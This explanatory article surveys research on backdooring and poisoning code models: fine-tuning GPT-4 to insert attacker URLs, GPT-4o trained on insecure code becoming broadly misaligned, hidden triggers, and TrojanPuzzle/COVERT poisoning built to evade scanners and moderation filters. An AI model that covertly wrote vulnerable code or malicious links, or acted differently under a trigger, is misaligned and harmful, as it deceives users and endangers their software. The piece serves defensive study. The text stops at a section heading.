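# Fine-tuning code models to emit malicious links and vulnerable code

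## How a code model can be changed to serve an attacker

A code model is a language model that writes program code, either by completing a file that a programmer has begun or by answering a request in plain English. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who can influence the training can influence the code. An attacker can train a model further so that it still writes programs that run, but adds a web address of the attacker's choosing or a security flaw that the attacker knows how to exploit. Researchers first demonstrated this around 2021 on two autocompletion systems, and have since repeated it on commercial models such as GPT-4 and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This is a problem of software supply chain security, which concerns all the outside code, tools and services that go into a piece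 of software.

### From training examples to altered code

A code model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or bits of punctuation. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far; the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a request x and an answer y made of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

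P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A code model produces a safe function call because safe calls usually followed similar text in its training code. The model does not check whether a call is safe or who owns a web address.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. The training program checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the sample answer, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampered coding models, explains that the model is usually trained to predict only the answers, with the requests serving as context. The model thus learns what should follow a given kind of request.

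Suppose every sample answer is competent code with one address changed. The original model already gives a high probability to almost every token in the sample, so training mainly corrects the few tokens of the address. After enough examples, the probabilities at that spot have shifted, while the surrounding code comes out much as before. The shift also affects requests that were not in the examples, because the same parameters produce every answer. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on altered addresses, and the new address appeared in answers to a question about the C language that was not in the training set.

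### Two programs that pass their tests

One request in that experiment was for a Python script that downloads and unzips a file. The altered answer also does this, but differs from a good answer in the host name, the part of the address that determines which computer replies. Anyone who runs the script unchanged downloads a file from the attacker's machine, possibly a virus. In a script that uploads something, the same change would send the user's data to the attacker.

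An ordinary functional test of this script checks that an unpacked file is in the folder afterwards. The altered script passes as long as the server returns a valid archive. Programmers also often test such code with a simulated network, so the test never uses the real address. Pelrine and colleagues thought that someone copying a suggestion could easily overlook the change. Even a careful reader has little evidence of a problem, because the only thing wrong with the address is who controls it, and the code doesn't show that.

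The other standard example, from *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), concerns Flask, a Python framework for web applications. A Flask page usually starts from a template, an HTML file with gaps that an engine named Jinja fills with data such as a visitor's name. According to the *Templates* page of Flask's documentation, Flask switches on automatic escaping when a program renders an HTML template with `render_template()`. Escaping replaces characters that have a meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that a browser displays as plain text. If a program instead calls Jinja directly, through `jinja2.Template().render()`, Flask's setting does not apply and the special characters go through unchanged.

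The two calls produce the same page for a visitor named Anna. The page also looks the same for a visitor named O'Neill, whether or not the apostrophe is sent as a character code. The results differ when someone enters a name that contains a script. `render_template()` displays the script as harmless text, while the direct call inserts a working script, which the browser of anyone who opens the page runs as though it came from the site. This is cross-site scripting, one of the most common flaws in web applications. A functional test that greets Anna passes in both versions, and only a test that enters hostile input tells them apart. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and also notes that both calls are valid code and suit their context.

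An automatic check can find the direct Jinja call more easily than an unfamiliar host name. The call is a known kind of mistake, so static analysis, which inspects code for known kinds of flaws without running it, can look for it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that an existing rule for this call in the scanner Semgrep flagged every file in which they had planted the call openly. No such rule matches an unfamiliar host name unless somebody has already listed it as malicious.

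### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. In its simpler form, the poisoned examples are ordinary Flask pages containing the unsafe call, and the model then tends to produce that call in any Flask page it completes. With a backdoor, the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, such as a word in a comment, a date, or the project the file belongs to. Without the trigger, the model writes the safe call, `render_template()`.

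Papers differ on what counts as a trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues call the Flask setting the trigger, since the model has no occasion to produce the unsafe call when writing, say, a sorting routine. Yan and colleagues class the same attack as poisoning without a trigger, and use the word only for something the attacker adds to the natural context. Their usage is more helpful for judging risk, because testing a model on Flask pages has a fair chance of exposing the unsafe call if the attacker has added no trigger, but a tester who doesn't know about an added trigger may run thousands of Flask pages without seeing the call.

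General tests of ability are a poor way to detect tampering in either case. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to be hostile to one politician, with no trigger. It scored 83.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 82.2 per cent for the unaltered model. The change had nothing to do with code, but the same limitation applies to code models, since a benchmark cannot detect changed behaviour on a subject it does not cover.

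### The measures

What the attacker wants the model to produce, be it a link, an insecure line or a command, is the payload. Syros and colleagues write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, τ(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and π(y) for the normal answer y rewritten to carry the payload. Two probabilities then describe a backdoor:

Attack success rate = Pr[ f(τ(x)) = π(y) ]

False-trigger rate = Pr[ f(x) = π(y) ]

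The attack success rate is the share of relevant trials in which the model produces the payload, and the false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a success rate close to one and a false-trigger rate close to zero. The false-trigger rate depends a good deal on which trigger-free inputs are tested. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore also tested inputs containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger, which is a harder test of precision than unrelated text.

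When poisoning uses no trigger, the only measure left is the success rate over the relevant requests. It means little unless compared with the unaltered model's rate, because code models write insecure code even when no attacker is involved. If a model already wrote the unsafe Flask call in 10 per cent of cases, poisoning that raised the rate to 15 per cent would have a modest effect.

The reported success rate also depends on how many completions are drawn. Aghakhani and colleagues drew several for each prompt and counted a success if at least one was insecure. For the simplest attack on their smaller model, the success rate was 41.88 per cent with ten completions and 56.88 per cent with fifty. A user who takes the first suggestion faces a lower risk than either figure. If each completion had the same independent chance p of being insecure, the chance of at least one insecure completion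 in n would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate for ten completions would then imply a p of about 5 per cent, and the rate for fifty would be about 93 per cent. The much smaller measured rise suggests that the attack worked repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training examples:

ρ = poisoned examples ÷ training examples

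A poisoning rate should always be reported with its base, because fifty poisoned examples added to a thousand clean ones are 5 per cent of the clean set but 4.8 per cent of the whole. A low rate is also less reassuring than it looks. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish, although those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Gibberish is a cruder thing to teach than a plausible line of insecure code, but any report of such an experiment should still give the absolute number of poisoned examples alongside the rate.

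### Three points of entry

An attacker can change a model's parameters in several ways, which differ in how much the attacker controls and who is harmed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

A malicious customer can use a hosted fine-tuning service, which lets customers fine-tune a company's closed model through an interface without receiving its weights (parameters). The customer uploads the examples, the company runs the training, and the customer builds the resulting model into a product such as a programming assistant. The people harmed are the users of that product and the users of the software they write with it. The company sees the training data and can refuse it. This route is narrowing at OpenAI, whose service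 the GPT-4 experiments used. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide states that the platform no longer admits new users, and a thread on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still sell training through an interface. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) marks the first anniversary of one such service.

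An honest developer can train a model that serves an attacker without the developer or the model's users knowing. Code models learn from very large numbers of public repositories, and Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes poisoned code there and waits for someone to collect it. The attacker controls only a small share of the data and does not control the model or the training method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning examples often come from crowdsourcing and open communities, which are hard to vet. How practical it is to poison fine-tuning data this way remains uncertain; Souly and colleagues remark that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of the public web. Insecure output does not prove that an attack took place. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) lists imperfect curation, which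 involves no malicious actor, as a separate threat, and a developer who collects carelessly written code may well end up with a model that produces insecure code.

An attacker has the most control when publishing a tampered checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, for others to download. Syros and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses the data, the training method, the trigger and the payload, then publishes the model with an innocent claim about its abilities. After that, the attacker has no control over who downloads it or how they run it. The model can harm those users beyond giving them bad code if they connect it to tools that execute its commands. The harm can also reach people who use later versions, since NIST notes that researchers have found backdoors that survive when a later user fine-tunes the model again. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your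 Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. Semgrep sells code-security tools and has no commercial reason to play down the danger, but it concedes in the same article that nobody can reliably detect such tampering.

### Thompson's compiler

The worry about tools that corrupt what they produce is much older than language models. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a case in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. It concerned a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and translated it wrongly: the resulting program accepted the user's real password and also one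 that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this. So Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the source code of the compiler itself and put both alterations back in during translation. Once the altered compiler was in place, Thompson could delete the changes from its source. Every later compiler built with it would inherit them, and neither the compiler's source nor the login program's would contain a trace. (Later retellings, Semgrep's among them, have the compiler tampering with every program; the lecture names only these two.)

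"No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you," Thompson concluded. A tampered code model resembles his compiler in that people use it without being able to read the part that causes the harm. The model is harder to inspect, since Semgrep points out that no method exists for weights comparable to the way an expert can take a binary compiler apart and work out what it does. However, the attack is easier to catch. Thompson's backdoor went straight into the binary, whereas a code model writes its payload into source code, where anyone who reads it can see the changed address or the unsafe Flask call.

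## Fine-tuning GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write malicious links and insecure code

In late 2023 OpenAI had just begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-4, then its strongest model. Pelrine and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR AI, used the service as a malicious customer might. They trained versions of GPT-4 that slandered a politician, gave out private email addresses or complied with harmful requests, and one version that put a URL of their choosing into example code. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for every fine-tuned GPT-4. It was also very small, and the details of its four trials matter more than the total.

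### Thirty-five examples and four trials

Pelrine and colleagues wrote five questions whose answers would naturally contain a web address, such as a request for an example of wget, a command-line program that downloads files. GPT-4 then generated similar examples, bringing the set to 35. In every answer, the team replaced the host name with a harmless placeholder, "examplesite.com". They mention no clean examples, so the poison rate was apparently 100 per cent. An earlier attempt with a less realistic placeholder seemed to fail, and they suspected that GPT-4 was less likely to write something that did not look like a web address.

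The researchers tested the fine-tuned model by hand. They asked it one question from the training set, about downloading and unzipping a file in Python. They then asked it a new question three times, about doing the same in C.

| Request | In the training data? | Where the placeholder appeared | What the program did with the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | In a note after the code | Unpacked it |
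| C, first run | No | In the code | Unpacked it |
| C, second run | No | Nowhere; the model used a different example host | Listed the contents without unpacking them |
| C, third run | No | In the code and in a note after it | Did not unpack it, because it used a library for another format |

Pelrine and colleagues count this as three successes in four, but an attacker might count fewer. The Python program took the address as an input, so the placeholder appeared only in the accompanying note on what to replace, and anyone who copied the program would not have copied an address. The third C program contained the placeholder, but it was followed by an instruction to put in the address of the file the user wanted. Only the first C answer had an altered address in the code and no advice to change it.

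The choice of question partly explains this. There is no correct address for a general example of downloading a file, so any answer must use a placeholder, which a sensible user will replace. The danger is greater when the user expects a real address, such as in a script that installs a well-known tool, but none of the four trials involved such a request.

Pelrine and colleagues also report no baseline answers from the unaltered GPT-4 to the same questions, though they treat another example host as its normal choice. Programmers often invent hosts with names like "examplesite" for illustrations, and GPT-4 learned from their code, so it may have occasionally written this host without fine-tuning. Using a random string of letters as the host name would have removed this doubt.

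### What four trials can support

Suppose, all the same, that the count of three in four is right. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. It suits small samples because, unlike the simplest textbook interval, it never runs below zero or above one. For an observed share p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

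[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.75 and n = 4, the interval is about 30 to 95 per cent. If only the answers with the placeholder in the code are counted, the result is two in four and the interval is 15 to 85 per cent.

Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the requests the attacker cares about. One of the four trials used a question from the training set, where success is easiest. The other three repeated a single question, so they estimate the success rate on that question (two in three, or 21 to 94 per cent) and provide very little evidence about any other. FAR AI's public account, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), reports the result as two out of three test queries from outside the dataset, which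 a reader could easily take to mean three different questions.

The experiment suggests that 35 examples and a little manual work can be enough for a customer to make GPT-4 insert a chosen address even when the programming language and question were not in the training examples. Pelrine and colleagues conjectured that a larger dataset would make the behaviour more consistent, and noted that an attacker could simply train on many common questions. Both ideas are plausible, but they did not test either.

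The team tested general ability only on the model it had fine-tuned against a politician, so it is unknown whether the link model still programmed as well as before. Two of the link model's three C programs failed to unpack the archive, though ordinary GPT-4 might have made the same mistakes. The placeholder address did not imitate a familiar site, so the experiment did not show whether GPT-4 learns a disguised address as readily. No programmers took part, so the suggestion that users would overlook the change was a guess, which later studies of developers tested.

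### Why the filter let the data through

OpenAI screened customers' training data with an automatic moderation filter, and the link dataset passed. The same filter rejected sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful answers that Pelrine and colleagues submitted for GPT-4. It also blocked datasets from other research groups that had worked on the older GPT-3.5.

The difference makes sense if the filter looked for harmful text. An answer that explains how to break into a school is plainly harmful, whereas a download script with an unfamiliar host name looks like an ordinary one. But the placeholder address was harmless, so a filter that checked every address against a list of known malicious sites would also have been right to accept this dataset. The result therefore doesn't show whether the filter would have rejected an address already on such a list.

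### Insecure code from GPT-4o

In a much larger experiment in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user (*Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*). According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the dataset was adapted from an earlier study of backdoored models and contains 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that has a vulnerability. Betley and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of its answers to coding requests held out from training.

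This is far better evidence on the present question than four manual trials, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. The held-out set contains 100 requests, mostly for Flask web applications, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which reused it. They closely resemble the training examples, so Tan and colleagues added two sets of general programming exercises to see how insecure coding carries over to less similar work. The dataset also mixes many kinds of flaw, so the overall rate of insecure code does not show how often the model would write one particular flaw in one particular place, which is what an attacker usually wants.

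Betley and colleagues were studying what else changes in a model that learns to write insecure code, not attacks on the software supply chain. To their surprise, the fine-tuned GPT-4o also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment is the field's word for behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

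Two control datasets help to explain the wider misbehaviour. One paired coding requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for an educational purpose, such as a security class. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the wider misbehaviour. The secure control rules out fine-tuning on code alone as the cause. The educational control suggests that insecure code alone is not enough, and that it matters whether the assistant in the examples is deceiving the user.

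According to one common explanation, training can most easily make a model more likely to write harmful, undisclosed code by making it behave more like a malicious character in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in GPT-4o, where they identified a pattern of internal activity that they call a toxic persona feature. Artificially strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions suppressed the misbehaviour.

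### How the wider misbehaviour could expose an attacker

An attacker who wants a model to write vulnerable code unnoticed would not want it to praise Nazis as well. This side effect is a clue that users may notice and that a provider can look for without inspecting any code.

How often misaligned answers appear depends a great deal on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original GPT-4o result was 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and it would still be enough for a tester to notice. If each answer independently had a 6 per cent chance of being misaligned, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misaligned answer in fifty.

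Later studies have reproduced the effect on GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment on six benchmarks and found increases on all of them, the largest on deception, at 23.1 percentage points, and a smaller one of 13.4 points on their own broad set of prompts. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the eight original questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour:

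| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |

The same insecure-code models showed no statistically detectable loss on MMLU, but the test used only 228 questions and could have missed a drop of a few points.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and that it sometimes signaled misalignment before their ordinary tests did. They propose checking for such features as an early-warning system. A company that hosts a fine-tuned model has the access to do this, unlike a tester who sees only the model's answers.

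All of this helps only if the side effect occurs, and it often doesn't. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models on the same insecure code, twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the wider misbehaviour both times. Even in susceptible models, the insecure coding appeared before the misalignment. In the seven training runs where open-weight models became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had on average 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill and no detectable misalignment. Customers cannot inspect such checkpoints for GPT-4o, but gentler training kept 97.7 per cent of its insecure-coding behaviour and removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein present this as good news for honest developers, and it is, but it also means that a model can regularly write insecure code and behave well, or nearly so, in every other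 respect.

It is also unclear whether altered links have this side effect. Pelrine and colleagues do not report asking their link model any questions outside programming. A set of 35 answers with a strange but harmless host name may look much less like deception than 6,000 answers with security holes.

### How a trigger could hide it

A backdoor can confine both the insecure code and its side effects to inputs that contain a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a backdoored model, and Tan and colleagues made another from GPT-4.1. Tan and colleagues' training set had 6,000 insecure answers to requests that contained an unusual marker and 6,000 secure answers to requests without it. Their model gave misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present and normal answers otherwise.

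The secure half of the data explains the result. A general shift towards malice fits a dataset of only insecure answers, but when half of the answers are secure, it makes that half less probable, so training favours a model that changes its behaviour when it sees the marker. A tester who does not know the marker then sees a well-behaved model, however many questions they ask about its values and intentions. These results concern answers to general questions, and an attacker would still need to know the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate for the code itself.

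An attacker may get some of this concealment without designing a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure-code dataset and ordinary helpful conversations. On the eight standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code. The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which made the prompt look a little like the training data. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, the rates rose to 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1.

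The models had evidently learned to distinguish coding from conversation, and the coding context became an unintended trigger for misbehaviour. A second round of training did not reliably remove it. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained programming cues. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment completely, but they tested with ordinary questions.

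Dubiński and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset. As before, the model behaved well on the standard questions, but it showed significant misalignment when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. Including a good reason for the insecure code in the training data therefore seems to restrict the misalignment to prompts that resemble that data rather than prevent it.

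Someone inspecting a suspect coding assistant can guess that coding tasks might trigger bad behavior, and phrasing the test questions as coding tasks would have exposed the mixed models. The same test would not expose a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains an arbitrary marker, because the inspector cannot guess the marker.

### Would instructions do the same job?

FAR AI's public account illustrates the link attack with a story. Alice, a criminal, fine-tunes GPT-4 to insert her web address in code and offers the model to learners as a service called CodeHelp. Bob, a tired developer, asks CodeHelp for a download script, glances at the result and runs it.

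Alice runs the service in this scenario, so she may not need fine-tuning. She could give an unaltered model hidden instructions about which address to use. She could also have her server replace addresses in the model's answers, which would work every time. Fine-tuning costs more, exposes her data to OpenAI's filter and, judging by the four trials, sometimes fails.

Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024), in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, showed that instructions alone could make ChatGPT harmful to its users, without any change to the model's parameters. They used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that any paying customer could write instructions for and share. Their "PHP Expert" supplied database code open to injection attacks, in which a visitor's input runs as a database command. Their "C Expert" wrote code that read user input without checking its length. Another assistant's code imported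 a library whose name differed by one letter from that of a popular machine-learning library, and a supposed IT helper directed a user with login trouble to a fake login page.

Antebi and colleagues show sample conversations but give no success rates, and they mention that some of their attempts were flagged and removed by OpenAI's defences or did not work as planned. Still, they demonstrated both malicious links and insecure code within about two months of the service's launch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, found that hidden instructions could still alter the code that much newer models write, and that automatic inspection could miss those instructions.

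Malicious instructions have a weakness that fine-tuning lacks, because a reviewer with access can read them but has nothing comparable to read in a model's parameters. When Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full configuration of each malicious assistant and asked it to look for attacks, it identified every one and explained where the problem was. They tested only a handful of rather blatant cases, however, and later work by Chen and colleagues shows that the result does not hold for subtler ones.

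The objection is right about Alice. Whoever controls the application gains little from fine-tuning. If the GPT-4 experiment is read as an example of a dishonest service, it shows little risk beyond the ordinary risk of using software run by criminals.

Fine-tuning poses a risk when the model or its training data passes from one party to another. Suppose a company hires a contractor to prepare examples of its coding style, then fine-tunes a model on them to build its own assistant. The company writes the instructions and runs the server, but the effect of the contractor's examples stays in the model's parameters after the contractor has left. Pelrine and colleagues note that a company that trains on material from its users is in a similar position. In their experiment with the politician, including 15 hostile examples among more than 2,000 benign ones raised the share of negative answers from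 5 to 30 per cent. Anyone who downloads a finished model from a stranger takes on the same risk.

In all these cases the payload has to work under conditions that the attacker did not choose. The link trials give no evidence on whether it would, because Pelrine and colleagues asked bare questions and did not report trying other operators' instructions. Dubiński and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since a small change in the instructions raised GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers from almost zero to more than a fifth. A success rate measured in the attacker's own set-up may be much higher, or lower, than the rate in the victim's.

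### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

The GPT experiments depended on OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, which is closing. OpenAI no longer accepts new customers for the service, and since July 2, 2026, it has also refused training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and all fine-tuned copies of these models will shut down on January 14, 2027, about a week after the last date for new training jobs.

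That schedule covers OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft has separately let customers fine-tune OpenAI models, as well as open-weight ones such as Llama, through its Foundry portal. Google and Amazon have also sold fine-tuning of closed models. OpenAI's withdrawal makes the 2023 experiment impossible to repeat in its original form, but it does not end the fine-tuning of closed models on customers' data.

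OpenAI's fine-tuning service screened training data with the filter that Pelrine and colleagues encountered in 2023. By early 2026, its training jobs also included an automatic test of whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. This test is a sensible precaution against customers who want a model to help with crimes, but it does little to detect a model that answers innocent requests with insecure code, because such requests contain nothing to refuse.

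Researchers who repeat the insecure-code experiment unintentionally test these checks. Costa and Vicente, and Dubiński and colleagues, both reported in 2026 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface on the dataset from Betley and colleagues, which had been public for about a year. Dubiński and colleagues also trained both models on recipes for poisoned fish dishes, mixed with harmless recipes. OpenAI may treat known researchers more leniently than other customers, so these results do not prove that a stranger would have passed the checks, but they do show that the service could accept thousands of examples of vulnerable code long after the problem had become well known.

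Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on the same insecure code through Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, and both became misaligned. A filter on Tinker would have been a weaker barrier than one at OpenAI, because Qwen's parameters are public and a customer rejected by the filter could run the training on rented machines.

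## Poisoning the training data of code models

In the GPT experiments, the attacker supplied the whole training set. An attacker who can only publish bad code for others to collect has much less control. Since 2020, researchers have simulated this weaker attacker by mixing poisoned files into real code, training a model on the mixture, and counting how often it suggests the planted flaw.

### Weak encryption settings in two autocompleters

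Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two autocompleters of the kind that code editors were then starting to use. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters. The other followed the design of Pythia, an older kind of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Both learned from 2,800 popular Python repositories on GitHub. The attack only had to change a single setting on a line of code.

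The team chose three weak settings. ECB is an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks look the same after encryption and reveal patterns in the message. SSLv3 is an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an attacker between the two computers steal login details. The third is a low number of hashing rounds for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password quicker to guess.

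For each setting, Schuster and colleagues added 800 files containing the weak choice to the training data. For ECB and SSLv3, they also added 800 files with ordinary uses of the same software modules, to protect the model's other suggestions. They do not give the total number of training files, so the poison rate is unknown. They trained one model of each type on all the poisoned files together and tested it on 1,500 files from other repositories, into which they had inserted lines that required one of these settings.

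Before poisoning, the GPT-2 system never put ECB first in its list of suggestions, and afterwards it always did. SSLv3 rose from 2.2 to 90.5 per cent of first suggestions, and the low number of hashing rounds from 0.6 to 77.4 per cent. Poisoning affected Pythia less. SSLv3 rose from zero to 39.5 per cent of its first suggestions, and it still never put ECB first.

Poisoning had almost no effect on general accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 system's top five suggestions included the right completion in 92.6 to 92.9 per cent of cases, compared with 92.7 per cent for the clean system. Accuracy did fall closer to the target, which a developer who checked only the general figure would have missed. On other settings, it fell from 41 to 29 per cent in the SSL module and from 60 to 50 per cent in the encryption module.

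Schuster and colleagues also tried to restrict the weak suggestions to one victim. Files from one company or project often share some text near the top, such as a copyright notice or the name of an in-house module. This text can act as the trigger. Among the poisoned files, those with the victim's text used the weak setting and the others used a safe one. They tested this on repositories, but the method would also suit any developer whose files carry a personal signature.

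For comparison, the team gave another attacker full control, letting it fine-tune the finished model directly. The table gives the share of cases in which the GPT-2 system put the weak setting first:

| Weak setting | Poisoned data, victim's files | Poisoned data, other files | Direct fine-tuning, victim's files | Direct fine-tuning, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
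| SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Few hashing rounds | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |

Direct fine-tuning singled out the victim almost perfectly, but poisoned data was less selective, even though the team had increased the number of examples to 3,000 weak and 3,000 safe ones for each victim. Schuster and colleagues say the attack "leaks" to other repositories. Leakage varies considerably with the model and the flaw, and the attack was more selective on Pythia with SSLv3, at 96.7 per cent for the victim and 11.7 per cent elsewhere. The 73 per cent targeted success rate highlighted in the paper's introduction comes from direct fine-tuning, so it overstates what someone who only publishes files can do.

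### TrojanPuzzle and COVERT

A developer can defend against Schuster and colleagues' attack by scanning the training data for insecure code and removing the files that contain it. Aghakhani and colleagues designed two attacks to evade this defense. COVERT puts the insecure code in places that scanners normally skip. TrojanPuzzle also leaves part of the insecure line out of every poisoned file, so that the model must complete the line itself. Aghakhani and colleagues compared both with a version of Schuster and colleagues' attack, which they call SIMPLE.

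The main target was the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a family of open-weight code models from Salesforce. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 per cent) were poisoned. The poisoned files came from ten original files, with sixteen copies or variants of each.

They ran the attack separately for four flaws. One was the cross-site scripting flaw in Flask pages. Another, path traversal, lets a visitor fetch files from outside the intended folder. The third was an unsafe way of loading data files, which can run commands hidden in them, and the last was a mistake in database queries that allows injection attacks. For each flaw they took 40 unseen files, cut each off just before the safe line, and counted a success if at least one of ten completions contained that exact flaw. The success rates below are averages over the four flaws and over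 three passes through the training data:

| Attack | 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

Hiding the poison from scanners therefore barely reduced COVERT's effect but cut TrojanPuzzle's by about half. TrojanPuzzle's rate is still well above the model's average of 3.75 per cent before fine-tuning, when it produced the path traversal flaw for 12.5 per cent of prompts, the database flaw for 2.5 per cent and the other two never.

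Results varied widely between the flaws. Cross-site scripting was the hardest to teach, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the unsafe call. It appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal flaw. If they are right, an attacker will find it easiest to promote mistakes that programmers already make often. Such mistakes are also the least suspicious, because an unpoisoned model makes them too.

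Longer training did not strengthen the attacks. For path traversal, SIMPLE succeeded on 72.5 per cent of prompts after two passes through the data and 45 per cent after ten. The researchers do not explain this result. They had expected the opposite because image classifiers fit poisoned examples more closely as training goes on.

Poisoning had a small, mixed effect on normal use. It did not change how well the model predicted ordinary Python files. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the poisoned 350-million-parameter models solved 5.29 per cent at the first try after three passes of fine-tuning, compared with 4.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. With fifty tries, they solved 14.63 per cent, compared with 17.68 per cent for the clean model. The larger poisoned models solved more than their clean counterpart with fifty tries.

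Aghakhani and colleagues also aimed the path traversal attack at one developer, using a line with the developer's name and email address as the trigger. After one training pass, the three attacks succeeded on 80.83 per cent of prompts on average, with fifty completions per prompt. All the reported success rates are for prompts that contain the line, so they show that the attack worked on the victim but don't measure how often the flaw would have appeared in other developers' code, the problem on which Schuster and colleagues' attack had fallen short.

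### CodeBreaker and leakage

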